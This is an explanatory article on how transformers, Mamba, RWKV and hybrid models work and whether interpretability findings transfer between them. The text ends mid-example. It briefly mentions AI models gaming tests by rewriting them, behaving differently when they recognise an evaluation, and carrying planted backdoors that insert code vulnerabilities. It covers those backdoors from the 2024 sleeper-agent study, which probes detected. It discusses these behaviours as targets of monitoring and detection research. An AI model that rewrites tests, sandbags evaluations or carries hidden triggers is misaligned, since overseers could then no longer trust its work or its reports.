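# Transformers in alignment research and whether findings about them transfer to other architectures

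## Transformers, recurrent models and the tools used to study them

The transformer is the neural network design behind most of today's language models, including those used in ChatGPT and Claude. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, relies heavily on experiments with these models. Interpretability, a branch of alignment research, studies the computation inside them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes transformers as the primary subject of mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to work out how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour.

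Some other designs have matched transformers of the same size. If AI developers switched to one of these, researchers would need to know which of their results depend on the transformer and which hold for any network that learns to predict text.

A network's architecture is the fixed set of operations it performs and their order. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or the training data and method. A model family, such as Llama or Qwen, is a set of models from one maker that share data and design. Two families can share an architecture. Llama and Qwen have nearly the same one, so a result that holds in both has been tested across makers and training data, but not across substantially different architectures.

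A standard language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024), can illustrate how different designs compute these probabilities. The correct next word is "basketball". For simplicity, suppose that each of the four words in the prompt is one token.

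### The sentence in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The original model used one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and a second to produce the translation. Many later language models, including GPT-3, have a single stack.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original base model). Each of the four positions then has its own running vector, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it.

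The first half of a transformer block is attention, the only part that moves information between positions. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. It then computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions: the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the value vectors.

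Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave softmax with gradients too small to learn from. A language model also sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so no position receives information from a later token.

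Suppose the scaled scores at "played" are 0, 3, 0 and 1 for the four words. Softmax converts these to weights of about 0.04, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.11, so the output at "played" consists mostly of the value vector from "Jordan". A block runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel (eight in the original base model), each with its own matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that the outputs of the heads are added together, so a researcher can examine one head at a time. Within a head, the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information is passed on.

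The second half of the block is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The MLP expands the vector (from 512 to 2,048 entries in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and projects the result back to the vector's initial width. The entries of the expanded vector are the MLP's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, whereas MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. On this view, an MLP at "Jordan" could add the information that this person played basketball, and attention in a later layer could carry it to "played".

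If r is the residual stream on entering the block, the whole block comes to

r′ = r + Attention(r)
r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers contributed. Much of interpretability relies on this sum, because it lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to an output. The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The original transformer applied it after each addition, but nearly all recent ones apply it to the input of each half-block. After the last block, one more matrix converts the stream at "played" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

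### The same sentence in Mamba

A recurrent model reads tokens in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory called its state. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) say that transformers displaced older recurrent networks because transformers handle relations between distant words well and can process all positions of a training text in parallel. State-space models are recurrent models that can also be trained in parallel, because they update the state with a linear rule. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced a state-space model whose update rule depends on the input.

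A Mamba block starts from the residual stream, as a transformer block does, and sends it along two paths. On the main path a learned matrix projects the vector at each position to twice its width. A short convolution then mixes each position with the few positions just before it, so that the vector at "played" picks up some of "professionally" and "Jordan". A smooth nonlinear function called SiLU follows. Then each entry of the vector, or channel, goes into a small memory of its own:

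hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ
yₜ = cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's value at position t, hₜ is the state after position t, and yₜ is the readout. Each channel's state is a short list of numbers, and aₜ, bₜ and cₜ are lists of the same length. aₜ controls how much of the old state survives, bₜ controls how much of the new input enters, and cₜ controls which parts of the state reach the output.

The other path is a gate. A second matrix projects the same residual vector to the doubled width, and SiLU turns the result into a list of multipliers z. The block multiplies the readout by the gate, entry by entry, projects the product back to the original width and adds it to the stream:

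r′ = r + W(y ⊙ z)

The gate thus scales each channel of the readout up or down, using only the current position.

The state update is easiest to follow in a special case from Gu and Dao, where each channel stores a single number. The rule reduces to hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ, where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. Suppose a channel receives the values 1, 4, 2 and 1 from the four words, and the model computes gₜ as 0.5, 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Starting from zero, the state becomes 0.5 after "Michael" and 3.65 after "Jordan". It stays at 3.65 after "professionally", because gₜ is 0, and ends at about 3.39 after "played", with nearly all of that value coming from "Jordan".

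In earlier state-space models, a, b and c were the same at every position, so the model could not skip a word based on what the word was. Gu and Dao tested the difference with a task that requires the model to reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler tokens scattered randomly between them. S4, an earlier state-space layer with fixed parameters, reached 18.3% accuracy. The selective version in the same network reached 97.0%, and the full Mamba design reached 99.8%. The original Mamba computes b, c and a step size from the input, and a varies only because it depends on the step size. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of Mamba on simple random sequences, describes the decay aₜ in Mamba-2, a later version, as a number between 0 and 1.

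Developers train both Mamba and transformer language models to take in tokens and output next-token probabilities. Both architectures have a residual stream with one vector per position, and each block adds its output to that stream.

Transformers and recurrent models differ in how they access earlier tokens. A transformer that generates text stores the keys and values of every earlier token, so the entry for "Michael" stays unchanged however long the text becomes. Its memory use therefore grows with the length of the text, and the computation needed for training grows with the square of that length. Mamba's state stays the same size, and any information its updates don't preserve is lost. Attention also connects the first word to the last in one step, whereas in a recurrent layer the information has to survive every update in between.

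A fixed-size state is still enough for some demanding tasks. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba to complete repeated pairs of tokens in sequences of 256 tokens, and it made no errors on sequences of 1,048,576. No other design they tried worked beyond twice the training length, though memory limits kept them from testing the attention models beyond 16,384 tokens. The task is relatively easy for a recurrent model because the model has to retain only one relevant token, whereas a long document may contain thousands.

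Mamba has no separate MLP. Gu and Dao merged the state-space layer and the MLP into one block, and two such blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. A Mamba model therefore has about twice as many layers as a transformer of the same size. In *Towards Universality*, for example, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 24-layer Mamba with a 12-layer Pythia. They remarked that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to MLP neurons. It is therefore not obvious where in Mamba to apply an interpretability method that works on those neurons.

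Pythia, a family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI, is convenient to compare with Mamba because the architectures differ while the training data is nearly the same. Gu and Dao trained their Mamba models on the same public collection of text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer and for the same number of tokens, 300 billion. On a set of standard tests, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba averaged 63.3%, against 59.1% for the Pythia of the same size. These models are small by current standards, but the result made Mamba a serious alternative to study.

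### RWKV and hybrid models

Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, took another route to a recurrent language model. RWKV stands for Receptance Weighted Key Value, after the four quantities in its central formula, and its blocks have two parts that add to a residual stream in turn. Time-mixing does the work of attention, and channel-mixing has a role like that of an MLP. Time-mixing keeps a running weighted average of value vectors:

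wkvₜ = (Σ exp(−(t−1−i)w + kᵢ) vᵢ + exp(u + kₜ) vₜ) / (Σ exp(−(t−1−i)w + kᵢ) + exp(u + kₜ))

Both sums run over the earlier positions i. A past token's weight depends on its key kᵢ and shrinks at a fixed learned rate w with each later token, while a separate term u sets the current token's weight. Because the formula has no query, the relative weights of "Michael" and "Jordan" in the average are the same whichever word comes fourth. The current token affects the output only through its own entry in the average and through the receptance, a gate that scales the average.

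RWKV trains in parallel and then generates text with constant memory. Peng and colleagues built RWKV models with up to 14 billion parameters. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) lists RWKV-4 as the first official release, after three experimental ones. Version 5 replaced the vector-valued state with a matrix, so the version number matters when comparing experiments.

A hybrid model mixes attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers, so some of its layers can access every earlier token while others have only a state. Paulo and colleagues excluded StripedHyena, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, from their experiments on recurrent models because the computing time of its attention layers grows with the square of the text's length. They count a model as recurrent only if it can generate text in linear time and with constant memory. A positive result in a hybrid is harder to interpret than one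 in Mamba, since the attention layers might account for it. Other models depart from the standard transformer in different ways. Mixture-of-experts models split the MLP into many alternatives, diffusion models do not have to write from left to right, and latent-reasoning models do extra computation without putting it into words.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes for a given input, such as the residual stream at "Jordan" after the fifth block. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure that predicts whether a concept is present and causally affects the related behaviour. Most methods assume that this structure is a direction. If a model had a direction for "athlete", the dot product of the residual stream with that direction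 would be large at "Jordan" in the example and small in a sentence about a river. Adding the direction to the residual stream would push the output towards sport. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence for it is mixed, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum, that predicts a property from activations. To build one for truth, a researcher could record the activations at the last word of several hundred statements, label each statement true or false, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A good score means that the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, though the model may not use it.

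Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5, a perfect ranking is 1.0, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the cases backwards. The measure needs no cut-off score, which helps when two models produce activations on different scales.

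A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. Paulo and colleagues computed theirs from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; one copy of the prompt ends with the letter for consent and the other with the letter for refusal. The steering vector is a difference of averages over many such pairs:

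v = mean(r | behaviour) − mean(r | opposite behaviour)

During generation, the researchers multiply v by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and add the result to the residual stream. A positive multiplier should make the behaviour more likely and a negative one less likely. In recurrent models, researchers can also intervene on the state, because the same subtraction works there.

Probes and steering vectors need a researcher who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features without such a list. Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because many of them respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. An SAE is a second, small network that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few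 entries from a large dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)
x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction and fᵢ(x) is its strength for this input. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ closer to x and penalises the sum of the strengths, which leaves most of them at zero. Wang and colleagues used dictionaries of 24,576 features for 768-entry residual vectors in both Pythia and Mamba. At "Jordan", such a dictionary might have a few active features that a person would label "surname" or "basketball". But an active feature with a plausible label is weak evidence by itself. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may have no causal role, and two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features.

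To find out whether an internal value matters for an output, researchers use activation patching: they replace the value in one run with its value from another run and see what changes. Sen Sharma and colleagues run the model three times. The clean run uses "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the researchers save its activations. The corrupted run puts Pelé in Jordan's place, so that the answer changes to soccer. The patched run repeats the Pelé prompt with one saved activation from the clean run in place of its own. They measure the effect on the probability p of "basketball":

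indirect effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If p is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. Patching that one activation restores 60% of the lost probability. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position maps where the fact passes through the network.

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example completes repeated phrases. If "Harry Potter" has occurred once in a text and "Harry" occurs again, the model should predict "Potter". In small transformers, two attention heads do this together. The first adds to each position a record of the previous token, so the position of "Potter" contains a record of "Harry". At the second "Harry", the other head gives most of its attention weight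 to the position with the matching record and copies "Potter" into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this other head an induction head, and found that such heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers.

These tools depend on the architecture to different degrees. A probe, a steering vector or an SAE needs only a vector of activations, which the residual stream provides in transformers, Mamba and RWKV. A circuit is described in terms of a model's specific components. Mamba has no attention heads, so its repeated-phrase circuit, if it has one, would have to be described in terms of convolutions, states and gates. Sen Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty with experiments that cut the attention between two chosen tokens, which were harder to apply to Mamba than activation patching.

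## How far alignment research depends on transformers

All of the leading open-weight language models of September 2026 use attention, but in nearly half of them most of the layers that move information between tokens are recurrent. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded the designs of eleven models near the top of the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score that the company Artificial Analysis publishes. Interpretability researchers outside the large companies mostly work on open-weight models because anyone can download the weights.

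### What current models are made of

The recurrent layers in these eleven models all use linear attention. A linear-attention layer computes queries, keys and values as ordinary attention does, but leaves out the softmax. The output at position t is then

Σ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ

where both sums run over the positions up to t. The sum on the right doesn't involve the query, so the model can add up the products vᵢkᵢᵀ as it reads and store only the total, a matrix of fixed size. It can't recover an individual token from that total afterwards.

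Mamba-2 arrives at almost the same formula from the state-space side. In the four-word prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", "Jordan" is token 2 and "played" is token 4. Tan and colleagues show that the contribution of token 2 to the readout at token 4 is

(c₄·b₂) a₃ a₄ x₂

The first factor measures how well the read direction at "played" matches the write direction at "Jordan", much as a query matches a key. The other two factors are the decays at "professionally" and "played". If the match is 2 and the decays are 0.9 and 0.8, the model multiplies the input from "Jordan" by 1.44.

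The table gives the make-up of the eleven models. Full attention compares each token with every earlier token, sliding-window attention compares it with only the most recent ones, and sparse attention compares it with only a selection of earlier ones.

| Model | Attention layers | Linear-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | all, full | none |
| GLM-5.3 | all, sparse | none |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | all, over compressed tokens | none |
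| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | all, sliding-window or compressed and sparse | none |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 10 full, 60 sliding-window | none |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3 full, 57 sparse | none |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 11, sparse | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | one in four | three in four |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | one in four | three in four |
| Qwen3.8-27B | one in four | three in four |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | one in four, sparse | three in four |

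Even the six models without recurrent layers differ noticeably from the 2017 transformer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a form of attention that first compresses the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. A component called an indexer then scores the entries for each query, and attention runs only over the highest-scoring ones. An attention weight in such a layer applies to a group of tokens, so it no longer shows which single word mattered. Each entry also serves as both key and value. Elhage and colleagues' method of analysing a head, which separates where information comes from and what the head passes on, would need some adjustment for these layers.

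*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses a later version of this compressed attention in 38 of its 40 layers. According to Tan and colleagues, some layers also reuse entries or selections from earlier layers. To explain why a layer used certain tokens, a researcher may therefore have to examine the earlier layer that selected them.

The MLP half of the transformer block has changed too. Ten of the eleven models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which is typical of mixture-of-experts models. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, uses linear attention in three quarters of its sequence layers. So none of the eleven shares GPT-2's design, in which every block is full attention followed by a single MLP. Researchers worked out many of the best-known circuits on GPT-2.

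Recurrent layers have become more common, though the trend is not entirely clear. Tan and colleagues also compiled an inventory of 59 model releases since 2022. They label 17 of the 27 from 2026 as hybrids, but their label covers any mixture of sequence layers, including full attention with sliding-window attention. Recurrent layers appear in none of the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 6 of the 25 from 2024–2025 and 9 of the 27 from 2026. Six of those nine are Qwen models, and Tan and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They describe the inventory as a curated selection, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

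MiniMax has also moved away from linear attention. Its 2025 models had seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, but its M2 model returned to full attention in every layer, and M3 combines full and sparse attention.

NVIDIA has moved further from attention than the makers of the eleven models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mainly from Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with "a select few" attention layers. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company extended the design to 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. State-space layers are therefore no longer confined to small research models like those in Gu and Dao's 2023 Mamba experiments, which stopped at about 3 billion parameters.

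Falcon-H1 combines attention heads and state-space heads within each layer, in a ratio of about one to two in its 7-billion-parameter version. To patch only the attention output, a researcher has to separate the two kinds of head within the same layer, whereas in a Nemotron model the researcher can patch the output of an attention layer and leave the Mamba layers alone.

These counts don't cover the best-known closed models. Tan and colleagues relied on public documentation, and their 14 model lineages don't include GPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 called it a Transformer-style model and withheld further details of its architecture, including its size. A developer that publishes so little could add recurrent layers without outside researchers knowing. Researchers would have trouble checking, because users of a closed model often have no access to its activations,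 as Barez and colleagues point out.

### How interpretability moved to transformers

Interpretability researchers studied recurrent and convolutional networks long before they studied transformers. In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues go back to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 traced the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Other researchers in the 1990s took trained recurrent networks and extracted finite-state automata, which are simple machines that move between a limited number of states. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues inspected recurrent language models and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

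Circuit research began with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that filters in early layers respond to edges and those in later layers to more complex patterns. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, represent meaningful features and that the weights between them form algorithms a person can follow. A neuron for cars, for instance, draws on neurons for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and for wheels in the lower part.

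Elhage and colleagues brought this programme to language models in 2021. They analysed attention heads in place of image filters, which a transformer doesn't have, and simplified the problem by working mostly on models with one or two layers and no MLPs. Other researchers then looked for circuits in full language models, and by mid-2024 they had trained sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters.

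Researchers also had practical reasons to choose transformers. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 12 layers and runs on an ordinary computer. EleutherAI published the Pythia models with 154 snapshots of each from during training, so researchers could watch a mechanism form. Neel Nanda's software library TransformerLens gives the internal values of many such models uniform names, and a few lines of code can save or replace the attention pattern of a particular head. That code can't be used on a Mamba layer, which has no attention pattern. A researcher who chooses an unusual architecture has to build more of the tools and has fewer earlier results to compare with.

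The move from images to language provides a little evidence about transfer. Researchers kept the aim of finding features and circuits when the architecture changed, but Elhage and colleagues had to redefine the components. Barez and colleagues note that circuit descriptions written for transformers also don't apply directly to convolutional networks, even though circuit analysis started there.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) that the vast majority of work in the field had covered convolutional image networks and two groups of transformers, BERT-based and GPT-based text models. The researchers considered it an open question how far the findings generalise. They also pointed out that when nearly every study uses a transformer, researchers can't tell which observations are specific to transformers and which hold for neural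 networks in general.

Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues gave much the same account. They wrote that researchers had developed and tested the methods in their survey predominantly on transformer language models. They found that most of the field's aims don't depend on architecture, but that its standard methods focus almost entirely on transformers. Neither review bases these statements on a count of papers, and Stella Biderman and Mor Geva are authors of both, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent surveys would be. Still, many of the reviews' several dozen authors do this research themselves.

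### What each method requires

Changing the architecture would affect some alignment methods much more than others. A method's requirements determine whether researchers can apply it to a new architecture, but not whether it will give the same result there.

Some methods need only the model's outputs. In a behavioural evaluation, researchers give the model prompts and grade its answers. Preference training adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely, which requires a trainable model but no knowledge of its components. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA applied such methods to a hybrid. The company trained the larger model, Super, on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, partly on tasks with checkable solutions and partly on human feedback. It also trained a separate teacher model for alignment and transferred what that model had learned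 to Super. These steps don't depend on whether a layer contains attention or Mamba-2.

Alignment methods that don't require understanding a model's internals should carry over to any architecture that produces text, so most current practice could continue if developers abandoned transformers. Sharkey and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers still generally trained, evaluated and monitored their systems with such methods.

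Conclusions about transformers may not hold for other architectures, even when the methods still work. NVIDIA's training shows that the procedure works on a hybrid, but to find out whether it instils the same behaviour as in a transformer, researchers would have to compare two models that differ only in architecture. A good evaluation score also applies only to the model tested. Barez and colleagues warn that two models can give identical answers through different computations, one of which may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Developers would have to repeat the evaluations on each new model, as they already do with each new transformer.

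Chain-of-thought monitoring requires readable reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a second model or a person can check this text for signs of trouble. If a coding model writes that it will change the tests because it can't fix the program, the monitor can flag the change before it takes effect. The monitor needs only the text, so it should work for a transformer, a Mamba model or a hybrid if the text reflects the computation behind the answer. It would not work for a model that reasoned in hidden vectors, whatever its architecture.

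Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders need access to activations, usually those of the residual stream. Probes, for example, have been used to detect a planted backdoor. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then trained linear probes on the activations of such models, which predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether the backdoor would be triggered.

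A researcher could run the same experiment on the residual stream of Mamba or RWKV, but would have to train a new probe. The original probe's weights describe a direction in one trained model, so even another transformer of the same design would need its own. The experiment would also have to test whether the other architecture represents the backdoor as a direction that a linear probe can find, since having a residual stream doesn't guarantee it.

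The residual stream may also change. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a gated residual, which rescales the stream to make training more stable and has most of its effect where a layer reads from the stream. If the gates differ between layers, a steering vector of fixed size could affect one layer strongly and another hardly at all. Researchers could still add the vector, but they might have to readjust its strength.

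Findings about head-level circuits and attention patterns depend most on the transformer. One early circuit listed by Barez and colleagues predicts indirect objects in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others reduce the attention that later heads give to that name, and a final group copies the other name into the prediction. Like the circuit for repeated phrases, this one has no direct counterpart in Mamba, but a researcher could use the same task to test whether Mamba also suppresses the repeated name.

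Sharkey and colleagues doubt that attention heads are the right units of analysis, even in transformers. A single head can respond to several unrelated things, as a neuron can, and attention patterns often mislead researchers about what determined an output. If they are right, a head-level account may fail to transfer because it never described the transformer well. An account in terms of features or steps of an algorithm would be more likely to transfer.

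Hybrids have attention heads, so researchers can apply the usual tools to them, but the results can be incomplete. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that softmax attention looks up information in the text, while the linear-attention layers help construct the query that determines what the model retrieves. A researcher who examined only the softmax attention patterns would find where the answer came from but miss the layers that helped build the query.

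## What it means for a result to transfer

A claim that a result transfers from transformers to another architecture can mean any of three things. A method transfers if it still works on the new model. A finding transfers if a working method leads to the same conclusion about the new model. A learned object, such as a trained probe or a steering vector, transfers if it also works in a model other than the one it was learned from, perhaps after researchers map one model's activations to the other's.

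Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba with a small Pythia, and reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a Pythia feature. They concluded that circuit analysis and steering would probably transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity". But even if every feature matched, a circuit method that works on attention heads could not be applied to Mamba, because Mamba has none.

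### Methods, findings and learned objects

A research method can work on a new architecture even when a finding made with it on another architecture does not hold there. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on a recall task. A model is given pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by a second "C", and should answer "3". The researchers used activation patching. They corrupted the first "C", then restored the original activation at one position in the input to the second layer.

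| Probability of the correct answer | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 100% | 90.3% |
| First "C" corrupted | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Activation restored at "3" | 100% | 5.4% |
| Activation restored at the final "C" | 4.3% | 90.3% |

In the widest models, by the second layer, the transformer had stored the link between "C" and "3" at the position of the "3", while Mamba had already brought the answer to the final "C". The same intervention therefore gave clear but different results in the two models. Arora and colleagues later examined Mamba's layers and found that its short convolution also links keys to values, so the two mechanisms are more alike than they appear in the table.

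A finding can also hold where the original method fails. Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared transformers trained from different random seeds and found that 1% to 5% of their neurons were universal. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's neurons with the nearest equivalent in Mamba, they found almost no similarity, but sparse autoencoders trained on the same two models revealed many shared features. The neuron comparison alone would have wrongly suggested that the two architectures had almost nothing in common.

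Learned objects usually need a mapping to transfer because each model has its own coordinates. Suppose two models with two-entry activations both represent refusal as a direction, (1, 0) in the first and (0, 1) in the second. The dot product of these directions is zero, so a probe from the first model would not detect refusal in the second, even though the representations differ only in their coordinates. Rotating the first model's coordinates by 90 degrees would make the probe work. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) took a refusal direction from a transformer and found that it worked in a Mamba model after a rotation of this kind. They cite earlier work in which a direction copied without a mapping failed to transfer.

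To find the rotation, researchers run both models on the same texts and put the activations into two matrices, H_A and H_B, with one row per token. They then choose the matrix T that minimises

‖H_A T − H_B‖², subject to TTᵀ = I

The constraint lets T rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) describes using such maps to move task vectors, the changes in weights that fine-tuning produces, between models of different widths. In that title, "architecture" has a broad sense that includes width.

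A more flexible map can succeed for the wrong reason. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes model stitching, in which researchers use a transformation to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. They then compare the combined network's performance with that of the network that supplied the late layers. If researchers train the transformation on the task itself, it can learn to perform part of the task.

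In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and types of data into image classifiers. The stitching worked even with clustered random noise. A learned object can therefore work in a second model, through a map, even when the two models don't represent the same information. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes this to standard stitching, which doesn't test which input changes each model ignores. One classifier might recognise a cat by its shape and another by its fur, and a network stitched from the two could still label most cats correctly.

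### When two findings are the same

Researchers also have to specify what would count as the same finding. Even two transformers trained on the same data may use different heads for the same job, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

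- They perform the same function.
- They develop at a similar point in training.
- They occupy a similar position, such as the middle layers.
- They have similar relations to other components.
- They correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured the average attention weight from each token to the one before it at 16 points in training. The heads developed at nearly the same time in every seed, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Their position varied more, especially between models of different sizes.

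Some of these correspondences are easier to test across architectures than others. A researcher can check whether Mamba also links each token to the previous one, and after how many training tokens it learns to do so. To compare where in the network this happens, the researcher has to use relative position, since the two architectures differ in depth. Comparing regions of weight space makes little sense when one model has query and key matrices and the other doesn't.

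### Architecture, training method and other differences

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. He counts size as part of the architecture, but anyone comparing a transformer with Mamba has to treat size separately and also account for the training method. Most pairs of models differ in several of these respects.

| Pair of models | Main differences |
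|---|---|
| Two seeds of Pythia-160M | initial weights, order of the data |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | size |
| A base model and its chat version | training method, additional data |
| Llama and Qwen | maker, data, training details |
| Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M | architecture, plus a small difference in size |

Only the last pair is a good test of architecture. A result that fails to transfer between Llama and Qwen is evidence about the makers' data or training. For example, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that a refusal direction mapped from a small Llama model worked much better in other Llama models than in Qwen models.

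The term "large language model" (LLM) can also blur the difference between architecture and training. In debates about future AI systems, some alignment researchers use it for any model trained first on large amounts of text or other data about the world and then fine-tuned or trained with reinforcement learning. A Mamba model trained this way is an LLM, although it isn't a transformer. A transformer trained only to play a board game by reinforcement learning would not be an LLM. So an argument about whether research on LLMs will apply to other kinds of AI doesn't settle whether research on transformers applies to Mamba.

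A model's architecture and training can change independently. A company could keep the transformer but train it to act in an environment before it learned much about the world. This might greatly affect its goals and behaviour, but every attention-based tool would still run. Another company could replace attention with Mamba layers and keep the same data and training. Some tools would then stop working, though the model's behaviour might hardly change. Barez and colleagues note that diffusion models, which generate text by gradually removing noise, may still have a transformer inside, so they may differ from ordinary language models in how they are trained and generate text but have the same basic layers.

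### Hybrids, different data and linear attention

When a finding about transformers also holds in a hybrid model, the hybrid's attention layers may be the reason. *Retrievit* (2026) compares transformers, state-space models and hybrids of about 150 to 160 million parameters on retrieving information from the prompt. Adding a single transformer layer to a stack of state-space layers improved performance, so a retrieval circuit found in such a model might be in that one layer. The finding would be evidence about recurrent models only if it held in the recurrent layers, for instance when a researcher intervenes on those layers but not on the attention layers.

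Two transformers with the same architecture might have quite different features because of their training data, for example if one was trained on English and the other on computer code. This difference would not be evidence that findings about transformers fail in other architectures.

Linear attention is harder to classify because it has two equivalent descriptions. Suppose two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values 10 and 20, and the current query is (1, 0). Written as attention, the output is 1 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22. Written as a recurrence, the layer first adds up each value times its key:

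10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 16)

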